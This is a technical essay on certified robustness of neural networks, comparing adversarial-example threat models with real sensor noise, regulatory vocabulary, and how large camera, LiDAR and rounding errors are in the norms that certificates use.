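In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) concluded that much of the research doesn't take the attacker seriously. They examined well over fifty papers on defences, including some on certified defences, and found nearly the same rules in all of them. The attacker receives a random image from the dataset, may add a perturbation of norm at most ε, and wins if the model misclassifies the result. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would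 have to follow these rules.

Gilmer and colleagues consider what various attackers need to preserve. A pirate who streams a boxing match must keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen. Someone who wants to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard has to look like a real person, though not like any particular one. A spammer must deliver an advertisement, but can design the image from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything. None of these attackers has to stay close to a randomly chosen original. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of an attacker whose altered input has to be indistinguishable from the original.

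The examples that defence papers give are weak. A vandal can knock over a stop sign or put a bag on it instead of computing a subtle pattern for it. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines can buy a clear spray intended to overexpose photographs of the number plate. A forger who tricks a cash machine into reading a larger amount on a cheque still has to fool the bank teller who later looks at it.

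An attacker can also submit unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It works against any model with a non-zero test error, and many of the defences they reviewed raise that error, which makes the attack easier.

They also tried cruder changes on a defence for handwritten digits that had survived many attempts to break it at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. When they changed background pixels freely and left the digit unchanged, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused misclassification, after a median of six attempts. A person can still read the digits in both cases. The norm is also a poor measure of visibility in the other direction, because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but is usually a large perturbation in any of these norms.

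Gilmer and colleagues say researchers can either study realistic attackers or give another reason for studying small perturbations. They find it appealing to present this research as a contribution to machine learning, because errors that an optimiser finds "are still just errors" and are worth removing. They also recommend measuring accuracy on images with Gaussian noise and other random changes. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini similarly concedes that a cat image altered to be misclassified as guacamole is "not a real threat", but says it reveals something fundamental about these models.

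Most of this criticism concerns the choice of attacker, so it does little to weaken the case for certificates as protection against sensor noise. A camera adds an error to a real scene, which is close to what the standard rules describe. The point about test error still applies, because an engineer worried only about noise may be better off without a certified model if it makes many more mistakes on clean images.

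### A minimum requirement

Goodfellow disagreed about the test set attack in a section of the same paper. He argued that the usual test set doesn't represent the conditions a model will meet, and that for security it matters whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and shared by many models. He would choose between models based on how often attacks are likely. On ImageNet, one hardened model had lower clean accuracy than an undefended one but did better under attack, so it was the better choice only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of its inputs.

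That calculation uses each model's accuracy under perturbations that an attack algorithm searched for. An engineer concerned with noise needs each model's accuracy under the camera's own noise, and the ranking may be different. An engineer misled by the name might put the share at 100%, because nearly every camera image contains some noise, and choose the hardened model.

In a 2023 reply to Gilmer and colleagues, Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers have other options, but argue that resistance to small perturbations is a minimum requirement for a model in a security-critical system. They add that the methods also apply to changes that aren't small in norm. For example, a rotation moves many pixels a long way, but a certifier can bound its angle instead. They also see no good replacement for norms. Nobody can formally define "looks the same", and if a second network judges similarity,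 an attacker can fool that network too.

The minimum-requirement argument holds for an attacker who can produce every perturbation in the ball. Someone with a roll of tape can change part of a road sign drastically but can't adjust each pixel in the car's camera by a chosen 2/255. A model that fails the small-norm test might still be safe from that person. It might also cope well with sensor noise, which rarely comes close to the worst combination of changes. A certificate guarantees protection against noise within its radius, but a model can handle noise well without one.

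Mangal and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't need an attacker. They describe a model that labels a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball. The model has learned to rely on something irrelevant, and a network whose answer depends on a meaningless pattern of tiny pixel changes has a similar fault. This is the kind of justification Gilmer and colleagues asked for, so the two sides are closer than the exchange suggests.

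### Selection can do an attacker's work

Catherine Olsson, in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), regards small-perturbation examples as a proof of concept. They show that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on its classifier never making an obvious mistake. Olsson also observes that a search for mistakes can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a process tries many inputs and keeps those that bring in the most clicks or money.

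Suppose an advertising filter wrongly approves one in every thousand versions of a banned advert. A seller's software generates 5,000 versions and keeps the ones that produce sales. Only the five or so that pass the filter can produce any, so the software keeps only versions that the filter wrongly approved, even if nobody at the seller's company knows the filter exists.

In the forum discussion of Olsson's essay, one reader understood the danger of optimising an imperfect measure but couldn't see how it related to small perturbations. The objection is fair, because selection makes errors more common than in a random sample, but the selected inputs needn't be close to any input the model gets right.

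Even without an adversary, a camera system can select the small perturbations that cause errors. An alarm might monitor an unchanging scene at 30 frames a second and sound if any single frame appears to show an intruder. If noise independently causes a false detection in one frame out of 10,000, the alarm will sound about eleven times an hour. This rule selects the frames with the most harmful noise. An error rate measured on randomly chosen frames doesn't apply to those frames, but a certificate for the clean scene does, as long as their noise is inside the ball.

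### Where laws and standards put it

The European Union's AI Act (2024) treats accidents and attacks separately. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as some medical devices and hiring tools, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fourth paragraph, on robustness, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Its fifth, on cybersecurity, covers outsiders who try to exploit a system's weaknesses. The fifth paragraph also describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model fail, so the Act defines them by intent.

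A noisy camera image therefore falls under the fourth paragraph, and an identical image from an attacker falls under the fifth. An ε-ball certificate is relevant evidence for both. A manufacturer whose security team handles everything with "adversarial" in the title could easily leave the certificate out of the robustness file. It might also skip certification for a sealed factory camera because it decides the camera has no attackers, even though the camera still has noise.

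*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 gives manufacturers more time to meet the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety rules.

Technical bodies don't agree on the vocabulary either. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), an international standard on assessing neural networks with formal methods, uses "stability" for the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. AI 100-2 (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST, classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks and describes an attacker who changes the model's answer with a minimal perturbation. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning,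 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes a trained model's stability under small input changes, such as those caused by sensor noise, from its robustness in adverse conditions, which include unusual and extreme inputs.

| Document | Term closest to the ε-ball property | Needs an attacker? | Needs a small change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Adversarial examples | Yes | No |
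| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Stability | No | No |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Adversarial examples | Yes | Yes |
| EASA concept paper | Stability of the trained model | No | Yes |

An aircraft manufacturer could present a certificate as evidence of stability without mentioning attacks, but NIST's taxonomy describes the same property only as the absence of a successful attack.

### Better names

"Local robustness", the term Mangal and colleagues define, is the best existing alternative. It doesn't specify the cause of the perturbation, and "local" means that each proof applies to one input. The term still needs a norm and a radius, as in "locally robust up to 2/255 in ℓ∞", for an engineer to know which errors the proof covers.

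"Stability" is the older term in this field, since Szegedy and colleagues used it in 2013, and it fits the point that a model can be consistently wrong. But statisticians call a learning algorithm stable if small changes to the training data barely affect the resulting model, and control engineers call a system stable if it settles down after a disturbance. A reader from either field could misunderstand a claim that a classifier is "stable".

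Control theory has a more useful term, "bounded disturbance". An engineer designing an autopilot may assume only that the wind never exceeds a certain strength, then prove that the aircraft stays within safe limits under every such wind. Some textbooks treat this problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the worst gust at each moment. That opponent, like the adversary in the ε-ball, is a mathematical device and doesn't imply hostile intent.

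The phrase also raises the question of how to choose the bound, ε. Researchers who think about attacks often choose an ε small enough to make the perturbation invisible. Goodfellow calls this a common misconception. He says the purpose of the norm is to extend a known label to as many nearby images as possible, so ε should be as large as it can be without changing the true class. For sensor noise, an engineer would set ε from the sensor's measured errors, whether or not a person could see them.

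## How large is sensor noise in the norms that certificates use?

For a device with only a few sensors, one certificate can cover almost all of the noise. Suppose a network reads five instruments, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and has a certificate with an ℓ∞ radius of 5σ. A single reading is off by more than 5σ about 5.7 times in ten million. One such error is enough to push the input out of the ball, so about 2.9 in a million sets of readings fall outside it. At one set per second, that happens about once every four days.

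Sensor noise in photographs is harder to cover because a photograph contains so many pixel values. The added difficulty depends on the norm, the light level and how much the software shrinks the picture.

### One radius for noise and attacks

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) used the same epsilon-ball for sensor noise and attacks. They simulated a robot that had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. A neural network estimated the future reward of each of 11 possible changes of heading. It learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.25 for a collision.

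The ball is a box around the other agent's measured position, so each of the position's two coordinates can be wrong by up to ε. The network's remaining inputs, such as the other agent's velocity, have a radius of zero. For each heading, the program computes a lower bound on the estimated reward anywhere in the box, and the robot takes the heading with the highest bound. Choosing a heading takes about 20 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a moving robot.

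Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how much value the robot loses by not knowing the true position. If no heading can be worth more than 0.9 anywhere in the box of possible positions, and the chosen one is worth at least 0.7 everywhere in it, the robot loses at most 0.2. This guarantee isn't local robustness, because the best heading may still differ from one point in the box to another. The values are the network's own estimates, so the guarantee depends on how well the network was trained.

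The experiments with noise mostly show the benefit of extra caution rather than of the guarantee itself. In one example, each coordinate had a random error of up to 0.4 metres, and the robot and the obstacle each had a radius of 0.5 metres. The ordinary robot crashed, but the robot with ε = 0.1 didn't. The errors in both coordinates fall within 0.1 metres only one time in sixteen, so the true position was usually outside the box that the guarantee covers.

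The gap is wider in their other test, in which a program uses four readings to keep a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. The score is the number of time steps before the pole tilts too far, up to 200. Random errors of up to 0.25 in every reading cut the average score from 199 to 141, and using a radius of 0.05 raised it to 180. On average, all four errors are within 0.05 in only one of every 625 sets of readings. The noise was also severe, since the largest error in the measured angle was greater than the tilt that ends an attempt, which is 12 degrees, or 0.21 radians.

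The ball was large enough to protect against attacks. Everett and colleagues report that an attack of size 0.075 reduced the cart's score from 200 to 105, and that a radius of 0.1 restored it to 200.

The best radius grew with the size of the attack, but Lütjens and colleagues found no such relation for noise, and the later experiments found a weaker one. They attribute this to the attack algorithm always picking a point on the edge of the ball, while random errors mostly fall well inside their limits. An engineer who sets ε to the largest possible error may therefore get a system more cautious than necessary. At a radius of 2.0, the robot moved away from the obstacle and never reached its goal.

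Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no finite radius covers all of it. Everett and colleagues suggest taking σ from the sensor's datasheet and setting ε to 2σ for 95% confidence. The 95% figure is right for one reading, but two independent readings are both within 2σ only 91% of the time, and five are all within it only 79% of the time. Covering five readings with 95% confidence requires a radius of about 2.6σ.

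### Bearings, satellites and laser scanners

Aviation has a similar case with more inputs. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a 2023 study, conducted with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, of a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground. The output is a number rather than a class, so the certifier has to show that small input errors can't change it too much.

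Collins also supplied this problem to the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues list three convolutional networks of different sizes, with perturbations of 5% to 40% on 2 to 16 inputs. If σ were 1% on the same scale, the smallest perturbation would be 5σ, and noise on 16 inputs would leave the ball about nine times in a million. But the network reads a window of past measurements, and a real sensor adds some error to every one of them, so a proof that perturbs 16 inputs and treats the rest as exact covers only part of the noise.

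In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) checked a region around each point in the test set, because the requirements apply to every possible input, which is too much to verify at once. They combined a method that tracks ranges through the network with simulations that search for counterexamples. The joint study concluded that such tools can provide evidence of stability and robustness for approval, but need to handle larger models.

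In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from Collins, Cofer (2023) expects approval for the most safety-critical functions to begin with networks that read a few numerical sensors with known minimum and maximum values. He explicitly excludes images. He uses "stability" in EASA's sense and notes that it is "related to adversarial inputs", so he treats sensor noise and attacks as one mathematical problem.

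*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), a spacecraft engineering paper, also defines local robustness for a "perturbation (noise)" of the inputs. Its verifier, Marabou, is complete for small ReLU networks, so in principle it can determine whether such a network is robust to a given perturbation. But the proofs cover only the networks, which are parts of a larger algorithm whose designers hadn't planned for verification. An engineer would still have to work out how large the sensor's noise is when it reaches the networks.

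A sensor with few readings can also have very large errors. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey et al., 2023) studies a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The car's network uses 21 of the scanner's 1,081 beams. When a metal surface reflects a beam away, the scanner reports its maximum distance, as if there were a gap in the wall. If the wall is one metre away and the scanner's limit is ten metres, that reading is wrong by nine metres.

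An ℓ∞ ball of nine metres would be useless, because the car would have to steer the same way whether or not the wall was there. These errors matter in practice, since controllers that had passed verification in simulation crashed on a real track, and covering the reflective surfaces made accidents much less common. Waite and colleagues call such errors "adversarial noise", meaning that they are large and appear suddenly, although nobody is attacking the car.

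### Why ℓ2 length grows with the number of values

ImageNet classifiers usually take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. If each value has independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, each squared error averages σ², so d squared errors sum to about dσ². The ℓ2 norm of the noise is the square root of that sum, about σ√d, which is about 388σ for this photograph.

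The length also varies little from one photograph to the next. Its standard deviation is about 0.7σ, because large and small errors average out over so many values. Almost all such noise therefore has a length between 386σ and 390σ.

In ℓ∞, only the largest error counts. A photograph has more chances of an extreme error than a set of five readings, but extreme Gaussian errors are so rare that the largest one grows slowly. Among 150,528 values, it is typically about 4.6σ. For a ball to contain the noise 95% of the time, it needs these radii:

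| Number of values | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0σ | 2.0σ |
| 5 | 2.6σ | 3.3σ |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 4.3σ | 57σ |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 5.1σ | 389σ |

Because the noise's length is so predictable, an ℓ2 certificate covers nearly all of the noise or nearly none of it. With a radius of 0.5 and σ = 0.00128, the noise falls inside the ball more than 99.9% of the time. At σ = 0.00130, it almost never does, and the earlier bound on the probability of an unchanged label drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0, even though the model itself would hardly behave differently. A warm sensor could easily raise σ by that much.

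The ℓ2 norm of an error that is the same everywhere also grows with √d. If a slightly long exposure raises every value by one brightness step, no one would notice the difference in the photograph, but the perturbation has size 1/255 in ℓ∞ and about 1.52 in ℓ2, three times a radius of 0.5.

### Rounding almost fills the ball

An ℓ∞ certificate at 1/255 covers 8-bit rounding for an image of any size, but the ℓ2 norm of the rounding error grows with image size. Rounding errors are spread roughly evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 steps, so their standard deviation is 0.29 steps. Over the 150,528 values in a 224×224 RGB image, this gives an ℓ2 norm of about 0.44 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale.

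Ordinary rounding error has a length of about 0.44, close to the radius of 0.5 at which randomized smoothing certified 49% of ImageNet photographs in 2019. The ball contains this error but leaves little room for other noise. Lengths of independent errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the other noise can have a length of up to about √(0.5² − 0.44²), or 0.24. That is a standard deviation of 0.16 brightness steps per value. If every value were off by the full half step, rounding alone would have a length of 0.76 and would fall outside the ball.

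Test images are already rounded, so they don't reveal this problem. Rounding counts as noise only when the reference input is what a perfect camera would have recorded.

### How much noise published certificates cover

The same arithmetic can be reversed to find the strongest Gaussian noise that stays inside a certified ball 95% of the time. The table below lists that noise level for some published results, with σ in brightness steps of 1/255. The CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet rows are for the standard networks in Kaulen's benchmark, and the ImageNet rows are from Cohen and colleagues.

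| Test set | Certified radius | Verified robust accuracy | Largest σ covered, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 in ℓ∞ | 66% | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 35% | 1.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 in ℓ∞ | 28% | 0.22 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 in ℓ2 | 49% | 0.33 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 in ℓ2 | 37% | 0.66 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 in ℓ2 | 19% | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 in ℓ2 | 12% | 2.0 |

None of these certificates covers noise much stronger than two brightness steps, and those that come close to that level apply to a minority of the images. Accuracy on clean photographs also falls at the larger radii. For ImageNet, the best model at radius 0.5 classifies 67% of them correctly, compared with 44% for the best model at radius 3.0.

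In randomized smoothing, σ measures the noise that the method adds, which is easy to confuse with the sensor noise that the certificate covers. The model with the radius of 0.5 votes over copies with added noise of σ = 0.25, or 64 brightness steps. This noise has a length of about 97, while the certificate covers perturbations only up to 0.5, a difference that Cohen and colleagues point out. Measured by σ, the sensor noise that the certificate covers is nearly 200 times weaker than the added noise.

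Higher resolution doesn't necessarily worsen the mismatch, even though it adds values. Cohen and colleagues note that a larger image can tolerate stronger noise before its content is lost. Doubling the width and height replaces each pixel with four, and averaging those four would halve the noise. In principle, a smoothed model could therefore use twice the σ and certify twice the radius. The length of the sensor's noise would also double, because there are four times as many values, so the ratio of noise length to certified radius would stay the same. A model trained for the smaller σ wouldn't gain the larger radius.

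### Cameras in good and poor light

EMVA 1288, the machine-vision industry's standard for measuring cameras, models the noise in a reading as the sum of three parts. The electronics add noise even in the dark, rounding adds a little more, and the light varies because it arrives as separate photons. Each detected photon frees an electron. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the number varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √N. A brighter pixel therefore has more noise in absolute terms but less relative to its signal.

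To compare this with certified radii, suppose a sensor's pixels hold up to 10,000 electrons and its electronics add noise of 3 electrons. These values are plausible but not measured from a particular camera. A photo of a plain grey card at half the maximum brightness gives 5,000 electrons per pixel. The noise is then √(5,000 + 3²), or about 71 electrons. That is 0.7% of the full scale, or 1.8 brightness steps.

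With one sixteenth of the light, each pixel collects about 312 electrons, and the camera multiplies the signal by 16 to restore the brightness. The noise falls to 18 electrons, but the multiplication raises it to 7.3 brightness steps. The next table gives the resulting noise sizes for a photograph of 150,528 values, before any noise reduction. The final row is from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made by adding noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs.

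| Source of noise | σ, in steps | Largest error, in steps | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Example sensor, full light | 1.8 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Example sensor, 1/16 of the light | 7.3 | 34 | 11 |
| Example sensor, 1/64 of the light | 15 | 70 | 23 |
| ImageNet-C, mildest Gaussian noise | 20 | 93 | 31 |

Even in full light, the ℓ2 norm of the noise is more than five times a radius of 0.5. The noise also falls outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 in about three photographs out of four. A typical value moves by less than two steps of 1/255, but the image leaves the ball if any one of its 150,528 values moves by more than eight.

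The contrast is partly due to the assumption that the model receives every sensor pixel at full resolution. Software often shrinks a photograph before classifying it. If each final value is the average of 100 independent readings, the noise is ten times weaker, and its length in full light falls to 0.27, which is within a radius of 0.5. But rounding the result to 8 bits adds an error of length 0.44, which brings the combined length to √(0.27² + 0.44²), or about 0.52, just outside the ball.

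In ℓ∞, shrinking the photograph usually brings the noise within 8/255, even with 1/64 of the light. The averaged noise is then about 1.5 steps, and its largest error is typically around seven steps. A verifier would still have to prove robustness at that radius for a network of this size. The certificates at 8/255 in the table above are for 32-by-32-pixel pictures, in which a distant traffic sign might occupy a single pixel.

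Real cameras complicate the calculation. Errors in neighbouring pixels are often related, because most colour sensors record only one colour per pixel and software fills in the other two from nearby pixels. Averaging then removes less noise. The brightness curve of ordinary image files also magnifies errors in dark areas. With the common sRGB curve, an error at 5% of full brightness becomes about 2.5 times as large. Noise reduction makes errors smaller, though it can also remove fine detail.

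Measuring the perturbation at the model's input is safer. The Smartphone Image Denoising Dataset (SIDD) contains repeated photographs of still scenes, taken with five phones in different light, and nearly noise-free references made by combining those photographs. An engineer can make such a reference with their own camera, subtract it from each photograph and compute the norm of the difference. Errors that appear in every photograph, such as those from dead pixels, also end up in the reference, so the engineer has to check for them separately.

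### A benchmark far outside the ball

The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has σ = 0.08, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Its ℓ2 norm of 31 is 62 times the radius of 0.5, and ten times the radius of 3.0 at which only 12% of photographs had certificates. Its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest error in any value, is near 93/255, while a common radius is 8/255. About 70% of the values, or more than 100,000, move by more than 8/255, so the noise would be outside the ball even without its few largest errors.

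The true lengths are slightly smaller than these because pixel values can't go below 0 or above 1. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) follows the benchmark's procedure of adding noise, clipping values to that range and then rounding to 8 bits. In an entirely black picture, clipping removes every negative error and reduces the length from 31 to about 22, but the reduction is much smaller in most photographs.

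Even the mildest noise in ImageNet-C, at 0.08, is strong for a camera in good light. If photon noise were the only source, a grey card would show that much noise when a white pixel collected just 78 electrons. For the example sensor, this would take less than one hundredth of full light and no noise reduction. A certificate that fails to cover ImageNet-C could still cover a good camera in a bright factory, so the benchmark is a poor basis for deciding that certificates are useless against noise in general.

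### A dead pixel reverses the order

ImageNet-C also includes photon noise and impulse noise, which Cohen and Gilmore attribute to dead pixels and bit errors. Impulse noise changes a few values by a large amount and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a defect makes one value wrong by 0.5. The perturbation's ℓ∞ size is about 128/255, which is 16 times the common radius. Its ℓ2 size is 0.5, so it lies exactly on the edge of the ball that rounding almost filled. Its ℓ0 size is 1, so a certificate that allowed any ten values to change would cover it.

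Even weak Gaussian noise changes essentially every value, so its ℓ0 size before rounding is 150,528, the largest possible. Rounding lowers that size only when the noise is well below half a brightness step, because the smallest errors then round to zero.

Most cameras produce both kinds of error. If a photograph has one badly wrong value and faint noise everywhere else, the noise puts it outside any practical ℓ0 ball, and the wrong value puts it outside any practical ℓ∞ ball.

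## Can the guaranteed set be enlarged or reshaped to hold sensor errors?

If a sensor's errors don't fit in the certified ball, an engineer can try to certify a larger ball or a set with a different shape. Enlarging the ball seems simpler because it changes only ε, not the norm or the verifier, but a large enough ball will include images that should get a different label.

### How far a ball can grow

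In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes. An accurate model can certify two such images at the same radius only if that radius is less than half the distance between them, because the certified balls can't overlap.

| Training set | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it, in steps of 1/255 |
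|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 27 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 23 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Yang and colleagues are optimistic because the radii that researchers usually study are well below these limits. They also prove that if classes are at least D apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust up to D/2. It picks the class that contains the nearest image. For a picture of a cat, the distance to the cat class is 0 and the distance to any other class is at least D. A perturbation of size D/2 changes each distance by at most D/2, so no other class can be closer than the cat class.

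In principle, then, the radius of 8/255 at which 35% of CIFAR-10 images have certificates could more than triple. The proof doesn't give a method for training such a model. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image closely resembles the one in the proof, but Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* that it misclassifies many new images. Two images of the same class can be 1.0 apart in ℓ∞, the largest possible distance, so ℓ∞ distance is a poor guide to class.

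Even a perfect training method couldn't make the ball wide enough for strong noise. For an image the size of CIFAR-10's, the ball needs a radius of 4.3σ to contain Gaussian noise 95% of the time, so a limit of 27 steps allows a σ of about 6.3 steps. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a σ of 20 steps and would need a radius of about 86 steps, or 0.34 of the pixel range. A ball that wide around either image of the closest CIFAR-10 pair would contain the other image.

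The problem extends beyond the closest pair. Park and colleagues found that, for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the nearest images were 0.309 apart on average and 0.412 at most. An accurate model can certify both images at radius 0.34 only if they are more than 0.68 apart. Every pair of classes therefore includes images that the model can't certify at that radius, though it could still certify many others.

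### Certificates that hold where the label should change

These distances overstate how far the guaranteed set can be enlarged, because an image can stop matching its label long before it becomes another photograph in the dataset. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, slightly below the limit of 27 steps, reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures. In another example, a change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain print, while random noise of the same size has no meaning to a viewer.

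If a certificate covers a change that alters the correct label, it guarantees a wrong answer on the changed input. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance, and they showed it in an MNIST classifier with a verified robust accuracy of at least 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, they found the most similar training digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the test digit by at most 0.4 per pixel. The classifier kept the original label for 96 of the altered digits but agreed with human labellers on only 63. On 50 other digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with human labellers 12% of the time.

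The proofs correctly showed that the model's answer stayed the same throughout the ball, but the digit itself changed within it. On automatically altered digits that had changed class, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five hardened models. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that norm-robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

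An enlarged ball can cause problems for a camera even if nobody draws these images. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and the change had an ℓ2 length of 19. The example sensor from the previous section has noise of length 23 at 1/64 of full light, so an ℓ2 ball around the goldfinch photograph that is large enough to include this noise also includes the pineapple image.

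Erasing a smaller object takes an even smaller perturbation. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 10 by 20 pixels and differs from the background by 0.1 in each of the 600 color values. Erasing the pedestrian takes a perturbation of length 0.1 × √600, or about 2.4. The same sensor's noise in full light has a length of 2.7. A model with an ℓ2 certificate large enough to cover that noise would therefore have to give the street the same label with and without the pedestrian.

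### Smoothing and the ℓ∞ norm

In full light, ℓ∞ distance separates sensor noise from the erasure of the pedestrian. A ball that holds the noise 95% of the time has a radius of about nine steps, and erasing the pedestrian changes values by more than 25. An ℓ∞ certificate for full-size photographs would therefore be useful. Randomized smoothing can handle networks of that size, but Gaussian smoothing gives its guarantee in ℓ2, and *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that other kinds of noise don't solve the problem.

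At a corner of an ℓ∞ ball, every value changes by ε. For a radius of 8/255 and an image with 150,528 values, a corner is 12.2 from the centre in ℓ2. With a p_A of 0.99, the smoothing formula requires a σ of 5.2 to certify that distance. This is more than five times the whole range from black to white, so the noise would hide almost all of the picture.

Blum and colleagues consider every possible noise distribution, not only the Gaussian. For a guarantee to work with any base classifier, shifting the noise by any perturbation v in the ball must leave its distribution almost unchanged. Otherwise some classifier could distinguish the shifted noise from the original, and its votes would change. The noise must therefore be wide in the direction of v compared with the length of v. An ℓ∞ ball contains long perturbations in at least d/2 perpendicular directions, so the noise must be wide in all of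 them. As a result, the variance needed in at least 99% of the pixels grows in proportion to d.

The theorem is better evidence for this growth than for the exact amount of noise needed. If the top class leads the runner-up by 50 percentage points, the theorem requires an average noise level of at least 0.61 for the radius and picture above, whereas Gaussian smoothing needs a σ of 18. Even noise of 0.61 would hide most of the picture's content. But the theorem applies only to methods that treat the network as a black box. It doesn't cover interval propagation and related methods, which use the network's structure but work poorly on networks this large.

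### Describing an error by its cause

Many sensor errors look enormous in a norm only because the norm is computed as if each pixel could change independently. An exposure error that raises all 150,528 values of a photograph by 0.1 has an ℓ2 length of about 39, yet a single number, the shift b, describes it. An engineer who knows that b lies between −0.1 and 0.1 needs a certificate only for that range.

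The two-input network from the first section shows how this works. At x = (0.6, 0.4), adding b to both inputs turns its neurons into

h₁ = ReLU(0.8 + b) and h₂ = ReLU(0.4 + 2b).

The answer is A as long as h₁ − h₂ is positive. If b ranges from −β to β, the smallest h₁ is 0.8 − β and the largest h₂ is 0.4 + 2β, so plain intervals certify the answer up to a β of 0.13, compared with 0.08 when the inputs move separately. If we keep the formulas instead of the intervals, h₁ − h₂ is 0.4 − b while both neurons are active, which is positive for every b below 0.4. The network tolerates a brightness shift about three times as large as the worst independent change to its two inputs.

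The set of shifted images is a line segment, so adding faint noise to one pixel moves the photograph off that segment. An engineer should therefore certify a combined set that allows a shift of up to β plus separate errors of up to ε. In the example, the difference is then at least 0.4 − β − 3ε while both neurons are active. With β = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, it is at least 0.05, so the answer stays A. A single input in this set can be off by 0.25, nearly twice the largest ℓ∞ radius of about 0.13, because most of that error is common to both inputs.

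Haze is almost as simple to model. *DeepCert* (2021) mixes each pixel x with the haze colour C to give (1 − t)x + tC. For a given photograph and haze colour, every pixel is a linear function of t, so a verifier can treat t as the network's only input.

Some kinds of blur don't need a verifier. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) points out that if blur replaces each pixel with the average of a square window, the window's width is a whole number of pixels. A 224 by 224 picture has only 223 blurred versions of this kind, and running the network on all of them is a complete proof.

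Motion blur depends on a length and an angle. *Estimation of motion blur kernel parameters using regression convolutional neural networks* (2023) counts 13,034 versions of the blur for 99 lengths and 180 angles. A computer could test all of these quickly, but the test would miss the lengths and angles in between, which a moving camera can also produce.

For a wildfire detector, *veriFIRE* (2026) describes blur with four numbers: two offsets in position, a blur width that depends on how the sensor was made, and the brightness of the target. The manufacturer's formula for the blur uses operations that verifiers can't handle, so the engineers trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The verifier treats the two networks as a single network that takes the four numbers as input, and checks it over a box of permitted values.

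This kind of proof applies to the imitation, not the manufacturer's formula. *veriFIRE* describes the difference as negligible compared with the sensor's own noise. That may well be true, but testing an approximation at many points doesn't bound its error everywhere else. With such a bound, the verifier could add a small ball around the imitation's output and extend the guarantee to the manufacturer's formula.

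### A camera that moves

Camera motion is harder because a change of angle alters each pixel differently, depending on what the camera sees there. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) certifies such changes without an imitation network. A homography is the formula for how the picture of a flat surface changes when the camera moves, which makes it well suited to a runway. The method works in stages:

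1. Write each pixel's value as a function of the camera's position and angle.
2. Find linear functions of position and angle that stay above and below that value over the whole range of motion.
3. Give these bounds to a verifier, which checks that no motion in the range changes the label.

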